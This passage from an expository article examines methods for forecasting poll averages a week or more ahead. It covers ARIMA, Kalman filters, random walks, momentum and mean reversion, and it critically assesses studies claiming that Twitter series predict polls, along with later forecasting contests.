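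ARIMA models work with the daily changes in a series:

today's change = a₁ × yesterday's change + … + aₚ × the change p days ago + today's error + m₁ × yesterday's error + … + m_q × the error q days ago

An error is the part of a day's change that the model did not predict. In the label ARIMA(p, d, q), p is the number of past changes in the model, d is the number of times the modeller has differenced the series, and q is the number of past errors. ARIMA(0,1,0) contains only today's error, so it gives the no-change forecast. In an ARIMA(1,1,0) model with a₁ = 0.5, each forecast change is half the one before. The last change in the example was 0.1, so the model adds 0.05, then 0.025 and so on, and its forecast reaches 52.8 by day 14.

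| Method | Forecast for day 14 |
|---|---|
| Mean of past values | 52.3 |
| No change | 52.7 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0), a₁ = 0.5 | 52.8 |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.8 | 53.1 |
| Straight line | 53.6 |

These forecasts differ by up to 1.3 points in the share, or 2.6 points in the lead. Seven values aren't enough to tell which is right, because that depends on how opinion moves and how the aggregator smooths the polls.

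For 2016, Bovet and colleagues chose an ARIMA(4,1,3) model, which has seven coefficients, using only the first three months of the Times average. Their selection rule was the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each extra coefficient. For each day after those three months, they fitted the model to all the values up to that day and forecast the average a week ahead.

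### A random walk seen through noisy polls

The five methods use only the published average. A forecaster can instead go back to the individual polls and estimate the opinion behind them. Jackman (2005), in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, describes a model with two equations:

poll result = opinion that day + the firm's house effect + sampling error

opinion today = opinion yesterday + a random step

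The second equation makes opinion a random walk. Each time a poll comes out, a Kalman filter updates the estimate of opinion:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (poll − house effect − old estimate)

gain = variance of the old estimate ÷ (variance of the old estimate + variance of the poll's sampling error)

Suppose the old estimate of a candidate's support is 52%, with a standard error of 0.8 points. A firm that usually overstates the candidate's support by 1 point then publishes a poll of 1,000 people showing 54%, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The gain, which is the weight given to the new poll, is 0.64/(0.64 + 2.56) = 0.2, so the new estimate is 52 + 0.2 × (54 − 1 − 52) = 52.2%.

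The steps average zero, so the model's forecast of opinion next week is its estimate for today. This is a no-change forecast from a better starting point. The uncertainty added by the steps grows with the square root of the horizon. If a typical daily step is 0.3 points, a week adds a standard deviation of 0.3 × √7 = 0.8 points.

Jackman applied the model to the 2004 Australian election, using 66 polls by five firms with more than 72,000 interviews. Differences between firms accounted for 41% of the variation in the polls' results. The worst, an internet poll with self-selected respondents, underestimated support for the governing Coalition by 5.7 points on average. Even with this much data, the starting point for a forecast was uncertain. In the second-last week of the campaign, the 95% intervals for the Coalition's support were up to 3.5 points wide, about as wide as if one firm had polled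 3,000 people a day. Jackman also used the election result to estimate the house effects, which a forecaster can't do during a campaign.

HuffPost's 2016 average was the output of a Kalman filter. If such a filter's assumptions are right, its estimate moves only when new polls differ from its predictions, so past polls don't help predict which way it will move next. The best forecast from polls alone would then be no change. But if the filter reacts too slowly to real changes, its estimate moves predictably, because later polls keep pulling it in the same direction.

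### Why a straight line is easy to beat

A straight line through three weeks of values looks like a reasonable baseline, but it does badly when there is no trend to find. Suppose the 21 daily values are independent noise around a constant level. The line's forecast for seven days later then has a variance of

1/21 + 17²/770 = 0.42

times the variance of the noise. The term 1/21 is the uncertainty about the line's height at its middle, day 11. The 17 is the number of days from there to the target, day 28, and 770 is the sum of the squared distances of the 21 days from the middle. The plain mean of the same values has a variance of only 1/21, or 0.05. In standard deviations, the line's forecast is about three times as variable as the mean.

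Almost 90% of the variance of the line's forecast comes from its slope. The true slope is zero, but the fitted slope is never exactly zero, and the forecast multiplies it by 17 days. Fitting the line to a shorter period increases the variance sharply. With seven days of data, as in the invented series, the variance is 3.7 times that of the noise. With 42 days it is only 0.15 times, but the line reacts more slowly to real changes.

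Real poll averages, unlike independent noise, are autocorrelated. Each value resembles the ones just before it, partly because successive averages share most of their polls and partly because opinion persists. A random walk is the extreme case of this. The table shows each method's expected squared error when forecasting the value seven days ahead. Errors are in units of the noise variance in the first row and the variance of one daily step in the second.

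| How the values behave | Mean of 21 days | Line through 21 days | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise around a constant | 1.05 | 1.42 | 2.00 |
| Random walk | 13.5 | 13.1 | 7.0 |

The entries in the first row include the noise in the target day's own value, which adds 1 to each forecast's variance. The no-change forecast is the worst of the three when values are independent, because it copies one day's noise. When values follow a random walk, no forecast has a smaller expected squared error, which is one reason forecasters use it as a baseline, as in *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods.

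The mean therefore loses its advantage once the values are strongly autocorrelated, but the line is still not the best forecast. In a random walk, the line's typical error is 37% larger than the no-change forecast's. The line also looks more reliable than it is, because a random walk often drifts in one direction for weeks, and a line fits such a stretch closely.

The line forecasts well only while a trend lasts. In 2016 its typical error was more than three times that of the ARIMA model, so a Twitter-based forecast did not need to be very accurate to beat the line.

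Straight lines also describe opinion poorly over the last weeks of a campaign. In *Bias and excess variance in election polling*, Tierney and Volfovsky (2024) estimated how far state polls had missed the results of US presidential elections. They used one model in which preferences change linearly and another in which they follow a random walk, and varied how many days of polls to include. Changing the number of days changed which candidate the polls appeared to have overestimated in 30% of the 221 contests under the linear model, and in 17% under the random walk.

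In Pennsylvania in 2008, some early polls strongly favoured the Republicans, so the fitted line had to slope steeply towards the Democrats. This moved its end point so far that it implied the polls had overstated Democratic support. Distant values have a large effect on where the line ends, and extrapolation increases that effect.

### Do polls have momentum?

Anyone who extends a trend assumes that polls have momentum, meaning that a rise this week makes another rise next week more likely. FiveThirtyEight, in *Senate update the momentum mirage* (2014), looked for momentum in its forecasts for 12 competitive Senate races. Between 2 and 16 September, the Republican's chance of winning rose in six states and fell in the other six. Over the next two weeks, the movement continued in the same direction in seven of the 12, close to the six expected by chance. Only two states had the same candidate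 gaining in all four two-week periods up to late October, and chance alone would produce 1.5 such states on average.

This is only indirect evidence about polls, because the figures were a model's probabilities, and modellers try to remove predictable movement from them. FiveThirtyEight explains that a model shows false momentum if it drops old polls too slowly, and false reversals if it drops them too quickly.

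In an earlier test of momentum, FiveThirtyEight's founder, Nate Silver, had found that a change in the polls in one period tended to reverse in the next. The economist Justin Wolfers replied in Brookings' *Detecting Political Momentum Is Harder Than You Think* (2010) that measurement error alone would produce this pattern. Suppose true support is 52% for three months, but the middle month's poll shows 53%. The first change is +1 point and the second is −1, although support never changed. If true support is constant and the polls' errors are independent, successive changes have a correlation of −0.5.

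Wolfers proposed comparing changes that have no poll in common, such as the change from month 1 to month 2 with the change from month 3 to month 4. He tried this on the Black unemployment rate, which visibly rises and falls in long runs. Adjacent monthly changes were negatively correlated, but changes without a shared month were positively correlated. He conjectured that polls would show the same pattern and bet Silver a fancy dinner on it, but he didn't have Silver's polling data to check.

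In *Every latest shift in the polls is news. But it shouldn’t be* (Good Authority, 2016), the statistician Andrew Gelman also distinguished noise from opinion. He described a Reuters/Ipsos tracking poll that had Clinton 15 points ahead of Trump on 9 March, 4 ahead on 13 March, 2 behind on 20 March and 15 ahead again on 29 March. He argued that polls are not a random walk, because after an unusual result the next one will probably be closer to the earlier polls.

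The political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien replied a few weeks later in Good Authority's *How to read the election polls* (2016). They agreed with Gelman about single polls but with Silver that polling averages approximately follow a random walk. Using presidential polls from 1952 to 2008, they compared each month's change in the average with the previous month's change and found a correlation of zero, so a candidate's gain in one month did not predict a gain in the next.

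Wolfers's argument applies here too. Even a monthly average contains some error, which lowers the correlation, so there could be slight momentum even when the measured correlation is zero. But momentum that slight wouldn't justify extending a line at full slope.

### Does support return to a predictable level?

A poll average could also be predictable because it tends to return to some level. Kaplan, Park and Gelman (2011), in *Understanding persuasion and activation in presidential campaigns*, contrast two accounts of a campaign. In the random-walk account, news and strategy move support, which is always equally likely to rise or fall. In the mean-reversion account, partisanship and the economy largely settle the outcome in advance, and the campaign helps voters reach the choice they were always likely to make. Their example is the 1988 election, when Michael Dukakis led by 10 points but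 informed experts were fairly sure that George Bush would win.

One formula covers both accounts:

forecast h days ahead = mean + ρʰ × (today's value − mean)

The persistence ρ is the share of the gap between the poll average and its mean that remains after one day. The forecast is no change from the current average if ρ = 1, and the mean if ρ = 0.

Kaplan and colleagues divided the National Annenberg Election Surveys of 2000, 2004 and 2008 into 144 snapshots of about 600 people each. Within each snapshot, they predicted votes from sex, race, age, education, income, region, religiosity, party identification and ideology. They measured how much these predictions reduced deviance, a standard measure of misfit, compared with giving everyone the same probability. In an evenly divided electorate, a perfect model would reduce deviance by 1.39 per person. The reduction grew over each campaign, from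 about 0.65 to 0.74 in 2000, 0.75 to 0.88 in 2004 and 0.60 to 0.80 in 2008. Voters were increasingly choosing the candidate that their background and party suggested.

This supports the idea that campaigns bring out existing loyalties, but it doesn't mean the poll average moves predictably. If equal numbers of wavering Republicans and Democrats return to their parties, the regressions fit better but the average doesn't change. The average moves only if one party has more voters to win back, as the Republicans presumably did when Dukakis was 10 points ahead.

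Kaplan and colleagues also limit their conclusion to periods of months. Suppose the average is at 53%, the fundamentals point to 50%, and ρ is 0.99. The average should fall by 1.9 points over 100 days but by only 0.2 over the next week. The two accounts therefore give almost the same one-week forecast.

Erikson and Wlezien describe a mixture of the two. Campaign events cause "bounces", which rarely last until election day, and "bumps", which do. The bumps add up to what they call a moving equilibrium, which follows a random walk. Bounces matter more at a one-week horizon than the slow pull of the fundamentals. If a party convention adds 2 points that fade evenly over two weeks, a no-change forecast made at the peak will be a point too high a week later, but the forecaster can correct for this only if they know that the gain is a bounce.

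It is also hard to know which level the polls will return to. *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States* (Linzer, 2012) lists forecasts that political scientists published before the 2008 election. Erikson and Wlezien gave Barack Obama a 72% chance of winning, Lewis-Beck and Tien predicted a toss-up, and Campbell gave John McCain an 83% chance. Obama won 53.7% of the two-party vote.

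Linzer's model starts from a historical forecast for each state and shifts towards the polls as election day approaches. Between polls, it assumes that opinion follows a random walk. It also separates long-term opinion in a state from short-term national effects that move every state together. Because it uses a historical forecast in place of the unknown election result, the model can make forecasts during a campaign, which Jackman's version could not.

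*Why is the PEC polls-only forecast so stable?* (2016), from the Princeton Election Consortium, describes an election forecast that uses only polls. It estimates where the race is centred from a weighted average of all the year's margins, and combines this with a random drift from the current polls. The pull towards that centre has months to act in an election forecast, but it adds little when predicting the poll average a few days ahead.

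### Calculating next week's average from its formula

A forecaster who knows an aggregator's formula and has its list of polls can do better than any method that uses only the published average. Next week's average will contain many polls that are already public. For an average of a fixed number of equally weighted polls:

next week's average = today's average + (sum of polls that will enter − sum of polls that will leave) ÷ number of polls

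The forecaster knows which polls will drop out of the average and only has to predict the ones that will enter, and recent polls are a good guide to those.

In the earlier example, support jumps from 50% to 53% on day 0, and a 14-poll average that gains one poll a day lags behind. On day 7, the average contains eight polls at 50, one at 51, one at 52 and four at 53, so it is 51.1. Over the next week, the seven oldest polls, all at 50, will drop out. If the seven new ones show 53 like the latest four, the average will rise by 7 × 3/14 = 1.5 points to 52.6 on day 14, which is what happens. The no-change forecast for day 14 is 51.1. A line through the last 21 days gives 50.8, which is below the current value because most of those days came before the average began to climb.

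Real polls are noisier than this. If each has 1,000 respondents, the mean of the latest four has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the mean of the seven new ones about 0.6. Only half of each error carries into the forecast, because the new polls will make up half of the average. Together they produce a typical error of about 0.5 points, still much smaller than the 1.5-point miss of the no-change forecast. When the old and new polls look alike, the method improves little on the no-change forecast.

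Overlap between averages also explains how an average can have momentum when opinion has none. Suppose opinion is a random walk with daily steps of 0.3 points, and one firm publishes a poll of 1,000 people every day. By the same arithmetic, successive weekly changes in a 14-poll average have a correlation of about 0.35. Without sampling error, the correlation would be 0.6. An ARIMA model can learn some of this momentum from past changes in the average, even without the individual polls.

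The share of next week's average that is already public depends on the formula. It is half for a 14-day window, and about 80% for Cook's weighted 60-day window if polls arrive at an even rate. For the Daybreak poll's seven-day average it is zero, but when forecasting only three days ahead, four of the seven days are already public.

The method is easiest to apply to a plain mean such as RealClearPolitics's, if the forecaster can tell when the site will drop a poll. It is hard to apply to the 2016 Times average, because the Times didn't publish its weights. A forecaster who knows which firms publish on a regular schedule can also allow for their house effects, if the aggregator hasn't fully removed them.

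Bovet and colleagues' poll-only comparisons included neither a forecast built from individual polls nor a no-change forecast. A forecast built from individual polls would have removed part of the Twitter series' advantage. In the 14-poll example, the typical interview is 9.5 days old in the published average and 6 days old in the seven newest polls. The typical tweet in a 9-day Twitter average is 4 days old, which makes it 5.5 days newer than the typical interview in the published average but only 2 days newer than the typical interview in the newest polls.

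## How social media forecasts have scored against poll-only forecasts

Tweets are newer than the interviews in a poll average, but this helps only if it brings forecasts closer to the figure the aggregator later publishes. Few researchers have tested this against a good poll-only method, and the result depends on the method. In 2016, Bovet and colleagues' Twitter forecast had a typical error two thirds smaller than that of a straight line through past polls, but a fifth larger than that of an ARIMA model.

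### What a fair test requires

To test a forecasting method fairly after an election, a researcher has to make each forecast using only what was available on its date. For a social media series, this rule applies to the tweets, the hashtag list, the classifier, the smoothing window, the lead, and the rescaling numbers A and b. It also applies to the polls, so the researcher should use the average published that day, not a later revision.

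To fit a model that forecasts seven days ahead, a researcher pairs each day's online figure with the poll average from a week later. On 1 September, the newest complete pair is the online figure for 25 August and the average for 1 September. The researcher can use tweets from the last week of August in the forecast, but not yet to estimate A and b.

One good forecast proves little, so the researcher repeats the exercise daily, forecasting 8 September on the 1st, 9 September on the 2nd, and so on. The researcher can keep the model's parameters fixed or refit them every day. Refitting usually helps, so if only one of two methods is refitted, a difference in their scores could come partly from the refitting rather than from the data.

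The test should include the no-change forecast, because it takes no work to produce and is hard to beat when opinion moves without a steady trend. A method that is less accurate than the no-change forecast has little practical use, even if it beats a straight-line extrapolation of the polls.

Researchers need to compare errors as well as correlations. In the 2016 test, the straight line's forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the Times average, while the constant forecast had none because it never changed. Yet the constant forecast was closer to the average, with an RMSE of 0.83 points against the line's 1.19.

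### Do tweets add anything to past polls?

A campaign analyst already has the polls, so the practical question is whether tweets improve a forecast that uses them. One regression can answer it:

poll(t + h) = b₀ + b₁ × poll(t) + a × online(t)

Here poll(t) is today's average, online(t) is today's smoothed online share, and h is the horizon in days. The equation becomes the no-change forecast when b₀ = 0, b₁ = 1 and a = 0. If a is zero, tweets add nothing to a forecast that already uses today's average. This can be true even if the online series and the polls have a correlation of 0.9, because both may follow the same opinion.

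Suppose a researcher forecasting a week ahead estimates b₀ = 12.2, b₁ = 0.7 and a = 0.06. With the poll average at 52.2 and the online share at 58, the forecast is 12.2 + 36.5 + 3.5 = 52.2, or no change. If the online share drops to 48 and the poll average stays the same, the forecast falls to 51.6.

The combined regression has to make smaller errors on days not used for fitting than the same equation without the last term. It isn't enough for a to differ from zero in the fitting data, because least squares never fits worse when a researcher adds another series. Even a column of random numbers will seem to help.

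Estimating each extra coefficient also raises the mean squared error on new data by a fraction of roughly 1/n, where n is the number of independent observations. Three months of training data contain 13 separate weeks, so at a one-week horizon a coefficient for the online series adds about 8% to the error, which the series has to offset by improving the forecast.

Controlling only for today's poll average can also overstate how much the online series adds. Poll averages have some momentum, so the online series may appear to predict a continuing rise that last week's average would have predicted just as well. Adding poll(t − 7) as a predictor can prevent this.

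### Why 69 days hold about ten weeks of evidence

The 2016 test ran for 69 days, from 1 September to 8 November, but that amounts to only about ten separate weeks because the seven-day forecasts overlap. A forecast made on Monday for the following Monday shares six of its seven days with one made on Tuesday for the following Tuesday. If the average moved in independent daily steps, the errors of no-change forecasts made on neighbouring days would have a correlation of 6/7, or 0.86, and the errors would be unrelated only for forecasts made at least seven days apart.

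Ten weeks are enough to detect a large difference between two methods but not a small one. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each has ten independent, normally distributed errors. By chance, one method's mean squared error would be at least 1.5 times the other's in about half of all tests, and at least 3.7 times the other's in about one test out of 20.

A day-by-day comparison is sharper. The Diebold–Mariano test subtracts one method's squared error from the other's for each day, then checks whether the average difference is further from zero than chance allows, using a margin of error that accounts for the overlap. It requires the daily errors, which Bovet and colleagues plotted but did not list, although they offer their data on request.

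### The 2016 test

Bovet and colleagues fitted the classifier, the scaling and the lead time to data from June to August, then kept them fixed until election day. Each forecast used the latest nine days of tweets to estimate the Times average seven days later.

They also used three methods to forecast the same average from the polls alone. The table gives the errors in Clinton's two-candidate share and in her lead over Trump.

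| Forecast, 7 days ahead | RMSE, share | RMSE, lead | Correlation | Polls used after 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(4,1,3) | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.91 | Every new daily value |
| Twitter | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.89 | None |
| Constant mean | 0.83 | 1.66 | None | None |
| Straight line through three weeks | 1.19 | 2.38 | 0.64 | Every new daily value |

Bovet and colleagues report that the Twitter forecast's RMSE of 0.40 was 66% lower than the straight-line forecast's 1.19 and 52% lower than the constant forecast's 0.83. It was 21% higher than the ARIMA model's 0.33.

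The 66% reduction is less impressive than it looks because it is measured against a poor forecast, a line drawn through the latest three weeks of polls. The line's error was 43% larger than that of a constant forecast that used no polls after August.

The article's text defines the constant as the mean of the poll average over the training period, but the chart's caption calls it only the average's "mean value". If Bovet and colleagues took the mean over the whole campaign, the constant used polls from after the forecast date, which no forecaster could have had. Its RMSE of 0.83 is almost the same as the 0.84 points by which the poll average typically differed from its campaign mean in the earlier calculation. A constant based on the summer alone could have done no better than that over the same days, so the 52% may understate Twitter's advantage.

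With ten independent weeks, only some of these gaps are convincing. The line's mean squared error was 8.9 times Twitter's, far more than chance would produce. The constant's was 4.3 times Twitter's, just above the 3.7 threshold, but a poll average can stay on one side of its mean for weeks, so the constant's errors probably amount to fewer than ten independent observations. Twitter's mean squared error was only 1.5 times the ARIMA model's, too small a difference to show which of the two is better.

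The typical errors in forecasting Clinton's lead differed by 0.14 points, which would rarely show up in an average rounded to whole numbers. But the Twitter forecast needed 171 million tweets, while the ARIMA model needs only past poll figures.

### What a no-change forecast would have scored

Bovet and colleagues report no figure for the no-change forecast. Its error is simply the amount by which the average moves in a week. For a series with a steady spread s around its mean, the RMSE is:

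s × √(2 × (1 − r₇))

r₇ is the correlation between the average and its own value seven days earlier. With a spread of 0.83 points, a no-change forecast would have beaten Twitter's error of 0.40 if r₇ was above 0.88, and the ARIMA model's 0.33 if it was above 0.92. Correlations that high are plausible for an average with a long memory, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether r₇ was that high.

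HuffPost's polling average gives a rough idea of how large the no-change forecast's errors would have been. Clinton's lead fell from 8 points in mid-August to 5 on 9 September, or about half a point of two-candidate share per week. During that decline, the no-change forecast would typically have missed by slightly more than Twitter's average error for the autumn. It would have missed by less in quiet weeks and by more after a shock. HuffPost's average differed from the Times's, but the no-change forecast would probably have come much closer to Twitter's accuracy than the straight line did.

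### Did the ARIMA model have an unfair advantage?

Bovet and colleagues argue that the comparison with the ARIMA model was uneven because they refitted that model to the polls every day but used the polls to scale the Twitter series only once. More than two months later, the Twitter series was still nearly as accurate as the ARIMA model, which they consider strong support for the lag between Twitter and the polls.

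A Twitter forecast made without new polls should be compared with a poll-only forecast that also lacks them. The only such forecast in the test was the constant, and the Twitter forecast had half its error. This is a good argument that tweets contain information on opinion, because a series unrelated to opinion is unlikely to have reduced the error that much.

The argument is much weaker as a defence of using Twitter to forecast. A campaign analyst in October 2016 could see the Times average every morning and had no reason to ignore it. The analyst could also have used new polls to correct the Twitter forecast. For instance, if a forecast made on 13 September turned out half a point too high on the 20th, the next one could start lower. Daily polls didn't guarantee a good forecast, though, since the straight-line forecast also used them and came last.

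An analyst could have combined the two methods. If the errors of two unbiased forecasts have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation ρ, the best weighted average of the two has an error variance of:

s₁² × s₂² × (1 − ρ²) ÷ (s₁² + s₂² − 2 × ρ × s₁ × s₂)

The table applies this to the ARIMA model's 0.33 and Twitter's 0.40, treating each RMSE as a standard deviation.

| Correlation between the two methods' errors | RMSE of the best combination |
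|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.825 | 0.33 |

If the errors of the two methods had a correlation of 0.825 (the ARIMA model's error of 0.33 divided by Twitter's 0.40), the best combined forecast would give Twitter no weight. At any lower correlation, adding tweets would have improved on the ARIMA model, even though tweets alone were less accurate. The two methods probably make different mistakes, since one lacks the newest tweets and the other the newest polls. But Bovet and colleagues published neither the correlation between the errors nor a combined forecast, so the 2016 test doesn't show whether combining tweets with polls would have helped.

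### How the claims changed between 2016 and 2018

The team publicised its early results 18 days before the election in a City College of New York press release, *Physicists develop analytics to predict poll trends* (2016). Using 73 million tweets sent up to 1 September, the researchers reported a correlation of 0.9 with the Times average and said they could forecast the polls "by 6 to 15 days". Makse, one of the three researchers, said the results suggested that Twitter analytics could replace the opinion polling industry at almost no cost. But the method takes the level of support from polls, so it could not estimate that level without them.

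A nine-day window uses up four days of the lead, so a lead of 6 to 15 days leaves a forecaster with 2 to 11 usable days.

For the test that began on 1 September, the April 2017 preprint reports the same errors for the Twitter, straight-line and constant forecasts as the 2018 article. The preprint does not include an ARIMA model, so the Twitter forecast has the smallest error in every comparison. Bovet and colleagues wrote in it that they could predict the polls up to 10 days in advance, although they had tested only 7-day forecasts. With a full lead of 11 days, a 10-day forecast allows a smoothing window of only three days, which would let through much more daily noise.

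In the article, the researchers added the ARIMA model and mostly replaced "predict" with words such as "estimate" and "agreement". They removed the 10-day lead from the abstract but kept it in the discussion. The preprint's discussion recommends the method for nowcasting the polls and presents Twitter as an early warning signal. The researchers left both points out of the article's discussion and added that the agreement with the polls held when they trained the model on only the first part of the data.

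The two versions also treat the election result differently. In the preprint, the researchers wrote that polls and Twitter had both failed to predict Trump's victory, and suggested that the gap in activity between the two camps could have served as a warning. In the article, they noted that Twitter agreed with the national popular vote, which Clinton won, and that it was unlikely to predict the Electoral College. The article describes what they had tested more accurately. The preprint's evidence that Twitter beats poll extrapolation comes from a comparison with a linear extrapolation that was less accurate than a constant forecast.

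### Forecasting economic confidence a month ahead

O'Connor and colleagues had already run the combined regression in 2010. They forecast Gallup's daily index of economic confidence, a poll but not an election poll, 30 days ahead. For each day, they fitted the model to earlier data only, then made the forecast from the sentiment ratio of tweets containing "jobs", averaged over the 15 days up to that day.

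For comparison, a second model forecast the index from its own latest value, multiplied by a coefficient and added to a constant, a slightly more flexible version of the no-change forecast. The third model used both the tweets and the latest value.

| Forecast, 30 days ahead | Correlation with the index | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.775 | 60.1% |
| Latest value of the index | 0.804 | 64.6% |
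| Both | 0.810 | 65.6% |

The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so if all three forecasts had the right level and scale, adding tweets to the latest value would cut the typical error by about 1.4%. O'Connor and colleagues call the improvement very small. They report only correlations, so their actual errors could differ. A gain of that size could easily be chance, because less than two years of data contain at most about 22 separate 30-day periods.

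The coefficient on the tweets was unstable. In 2008 and early 2009 it was close to zero and sometimes negative, and the tweets showed no sign of the index's rise in August and September 2008. The forecast from tweets alone still did fairly well in that period because the researchers refitted its constant to past polls every day, so the correlation of 0.775 partly reflects the polls.

The tweets became much better predictors from mid-2009, as consumer confidence rose steadily. O'Connor and colleagues suggest that Twitter itself may have changed, since the number of messages grew 50-fold over the two years and the early users were probably less representative. A single correlation for the whole period hides this improvement. A forecaster in early 2009 would have had good reason to drop the tweets just before they became useful.

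### Studies that report only a correlation

Most other studies compare an online series with the polls but don't test it against a poll-only forecast. Bovet and colleagues cite work on the 2016 Brexit referendum by Amador Diaz Lopez and colleagues (2017), who trained a classifier on hashtags, as the 2016 US study did. The number of tweets supporting Leave had a correlation of 0.852 with a moving average of the polls. A slow-moving poll average can correlate that strongly with its own value a week earlier, so the no-change forecast might have done just as well.

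How well social media sentiment appears to track the polls also depends on which poll is used. O'Connor and colleagues describe a 2008 analysis of Facebook posts by Lindsay, whose daily sentiment score led the Rasmussen tracking poll from June to October 2008 and had a correlation of 0.57 with it. Their own Twitter sentiment score had a correlation of 0.44 with the same poll, but only with a different lead and window. Its correlation with the average of 46 polling series was the −0.08 reported earlier.

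In the 2013 German election, the strongest relationship Jungherr and colleagues found was between the Greens' poll numbers and counts of positive and negative hashtags about the party. The correlation was −0.56, so the Greens tended to poll worse when the hashtags were more favorable. Researchers who allow a negative slope when fitting a model can make such a result look like a good match, but a forecaster would not have guessed the sign beforehand.

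### Forecasting contests on future poll averages

Since 2025, several forecasting sites have asked the public to predict what a poll average will be on a set date. Participants can use any information, including social media, so it is unclear which sources the crowd's combined forecast reflects.

In *What will Donald Trump's net approval on the issue of Trade be* (2025), Metaculus asked on 28 May 2025 where Silver Bulletin's average would stand four weeks later. The 77 forecasters put 37% on the correct range, −20 to −14, and 31.7% on the range just above it. *What will Donald Trump's net approval on the issue of the Economy* (2025), also on Metaculus, ended with 42.6% on the correct range, −15 to −10, and 31.9% on the next one up. Equal probabilities would have put 25% on each of the four ranges, so the crowd did better than guessing. But the two questions cover the same president in the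 same four weeks, so they are little more than one test. Metaculus also scored the participants against one another, with no poll-only forecast among them.

Crowds do worse over longer horizons. In mid-November 2025, 143 Metaculus forecasters had a combined estimate of −11.2 for Trump's net approval on 2 November 2026 (skmmcj, 2025, *What will Donald Trump's net approval be on November 2, 2026*). On 29 October 2026, four days before the target date, his net approval was −22.8 in Silver Bulletin's average, −23 in the New York Times's and −21.7 in RealClearPolling's (Stevenson, 2026, *How Trump's approval rating has changed before midterms*). The crowd's estimate was 10.5 to 11.8 points higher than these averages.

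Poll-only forecasts would have been no better. Stevenson found that Trump's net approval on these averages and a fourth tracker was 11 to 11.8 points worse than at the start of the year. A 1 January forecast of no change would therefore have missed by as much as the crowd's forecast made six weeks earlier.

The same drift appears in another contest, Good Judgment Open's *What will the US president's net approval rating be* (2025). When it opened on 25 August 2025, its background note listed Trump's net approval two weeks earlier as −8.2. By the time it closed on 3 December, the crowd gave a 98% chance that the figure would be below −12. If the crowd was right, a forecast of no change from the August figure missed by more than 3.8 points.

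In Good Judgment Open's *What will the US president's approval rating be* (2025), the crowd's central estimate of Trump's approval in January 2026 fell from about 42.1% to 40.5% in one month, taking the midpoint of each range. The target date hadn't changed, yet this drop of about 1.6 points was far larger than the one-week errors in the 2016 test.

Prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, also cover poll averages. Struct, a site that tracks these markets, lists a contract on whether Silver Bulletin would put Trump's approval at 42.5% or more on 27 February 2026. Under the contract's rules, a day's figure becomes final once the next day's figure appears, so later revisions don't count. The contract had only 102 traders and about $8,000 in volume, too little for its price to be a strong benchmark.

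Forecasters still extend poll averages in straight lines. *Nate Silver warns Trump’s struggling approval rating could get even worse* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Silver Bulletin had Trump's approval at 35.9% on 25 November 2026, and that Nate Silver calculated the current trend would take it to about 27% by Election Day 2028. That is a fall of 8.9 points in 713 days, or 0.09 points a week, so a one-week forecast from this line is practically identical to a no-change forecast.

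A line extrapolated from the polls depends heavily on the period chosen. Silver Bulletin's figure for Trump's approval fell 1.4 points, from 37.3% to 35.9%, in the 27 days after 29 October. At that pace, it would be below zero by Election Day 2028.

### The studies side by side

None of these contests scored a social media series separately, so the best evidence still comes from older studies. The table lists the studies that compared an online series or a language model's answers with polls, then the two contests whose outcomes allow a comparison. Errors are RMSEs in points unless noted otherwise, and r is a correlation.

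| Study | Target | Result of the method | Poll-only result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bovet and colleagues | Times average, 2016, 7 days ahead | 0.40 | ARIMA 0.33, constant 0.83, line 1.19 |
| O’Connor and colleagues | Gallup economic confidence, 30 days ahead | r = 0.775, or 0.810 with the latest poll | r = 0.804 |
| O’Connor and colleagues | Michigan consumer sentiment, 50 days ahead | r = 0.64 | r = 0.86, from Gallup at 20 days |
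| Lampos and colleagues | Next five UK polls | 1.48 | Last poll 1.72, mean 1.69 |
| Lampos and colleagues | Next five Austrian polls | 1.44 | Last poll 1.47, mean 1.85 |
| Beauchamp | State polls, 2012 | Better than past polls, according to the 2014 abstract | No figure in the abstract |
| Cody and colleagues | Obama's approval, one quarter ahead | r = 0.76 | Not reported |
| Amador Diaz Lopez and colleagues | Average of Brexit polls | r = 0.85 | Not reported |
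| Jungherr and colleagues | German party polls, 2013 | r = 0.28 at best for mentions | Not reported |
| Ferg and colleagues | Trump's approval, 2017–19 | r = 0.52, beaten by 4.6% of placebo words | Not reported |
| Conrad and colleagues | Michigan consumer sentiment | r = 0.65, or 0.00 with another sentiment formula | Not reported |
| Cerina and Duch | FiveThirtyEight's 2020 average, same day | r = 0.83 for Democrats, 0.2 for Republicans | Not reported |
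| Cerina | National poll average, 2024 | 0.18 probability of moving in step with it | 0.38 for YouGov's polls |
| Parikh and colleagues | Harris's favourability, 2024 | Median about 10 to 15 points too high | Not reported |
| Metaculus crowd | Trump's net approval on trade, 4 weeks ahead | 37% on the correct range | Not reported |
| Metaculus crowd | Trump's net approval, nearly a year ahead | Missed by 10.5 to 11.8 points | No change from 1 January 2026 missed by 11 to 11.8 |

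## What happens when the polls change direction abruptly

An RMSE for a whole autumn combines calm weeks with the few days around a turn in the polls. An online series adds little in calm weeks, because past polls already predict the next ones well. It can add the most at an abrupt reversal, when a poll average switches between rising and falling within a few days.

### A reversal, day by day

Suppose a poll average rises by 0.1 points a day for several weeks, peaks on day 0, then falls by 0.1 points a day. On day 0 a forecaster fits a straight line to the last 21 days and extends it by a week, which puts the average 0.7 points above the peak. On day 7 the average is 0.7 points below the peak, so the line misses by 1.4 points. The no-change forecast misses by 0.7 points.

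Now suppose the forecaster has an online series that follows the same rise and fall. As in 2016, the series leads the polls by 11 days and the forecaster averages its latest nine days, which leaves a usable lead of seven days. The raw series peaks on day −11, so by day 0 all nine days in the average come after the peak, and the forecast for day 7 is exactly right.

The table gives each method's forecast for the average seven days later, in points above or below the peak.

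| Day of forecast | Average that day | Average 7 days later | No change | 21-day line | Online series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | −0.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0.0 | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
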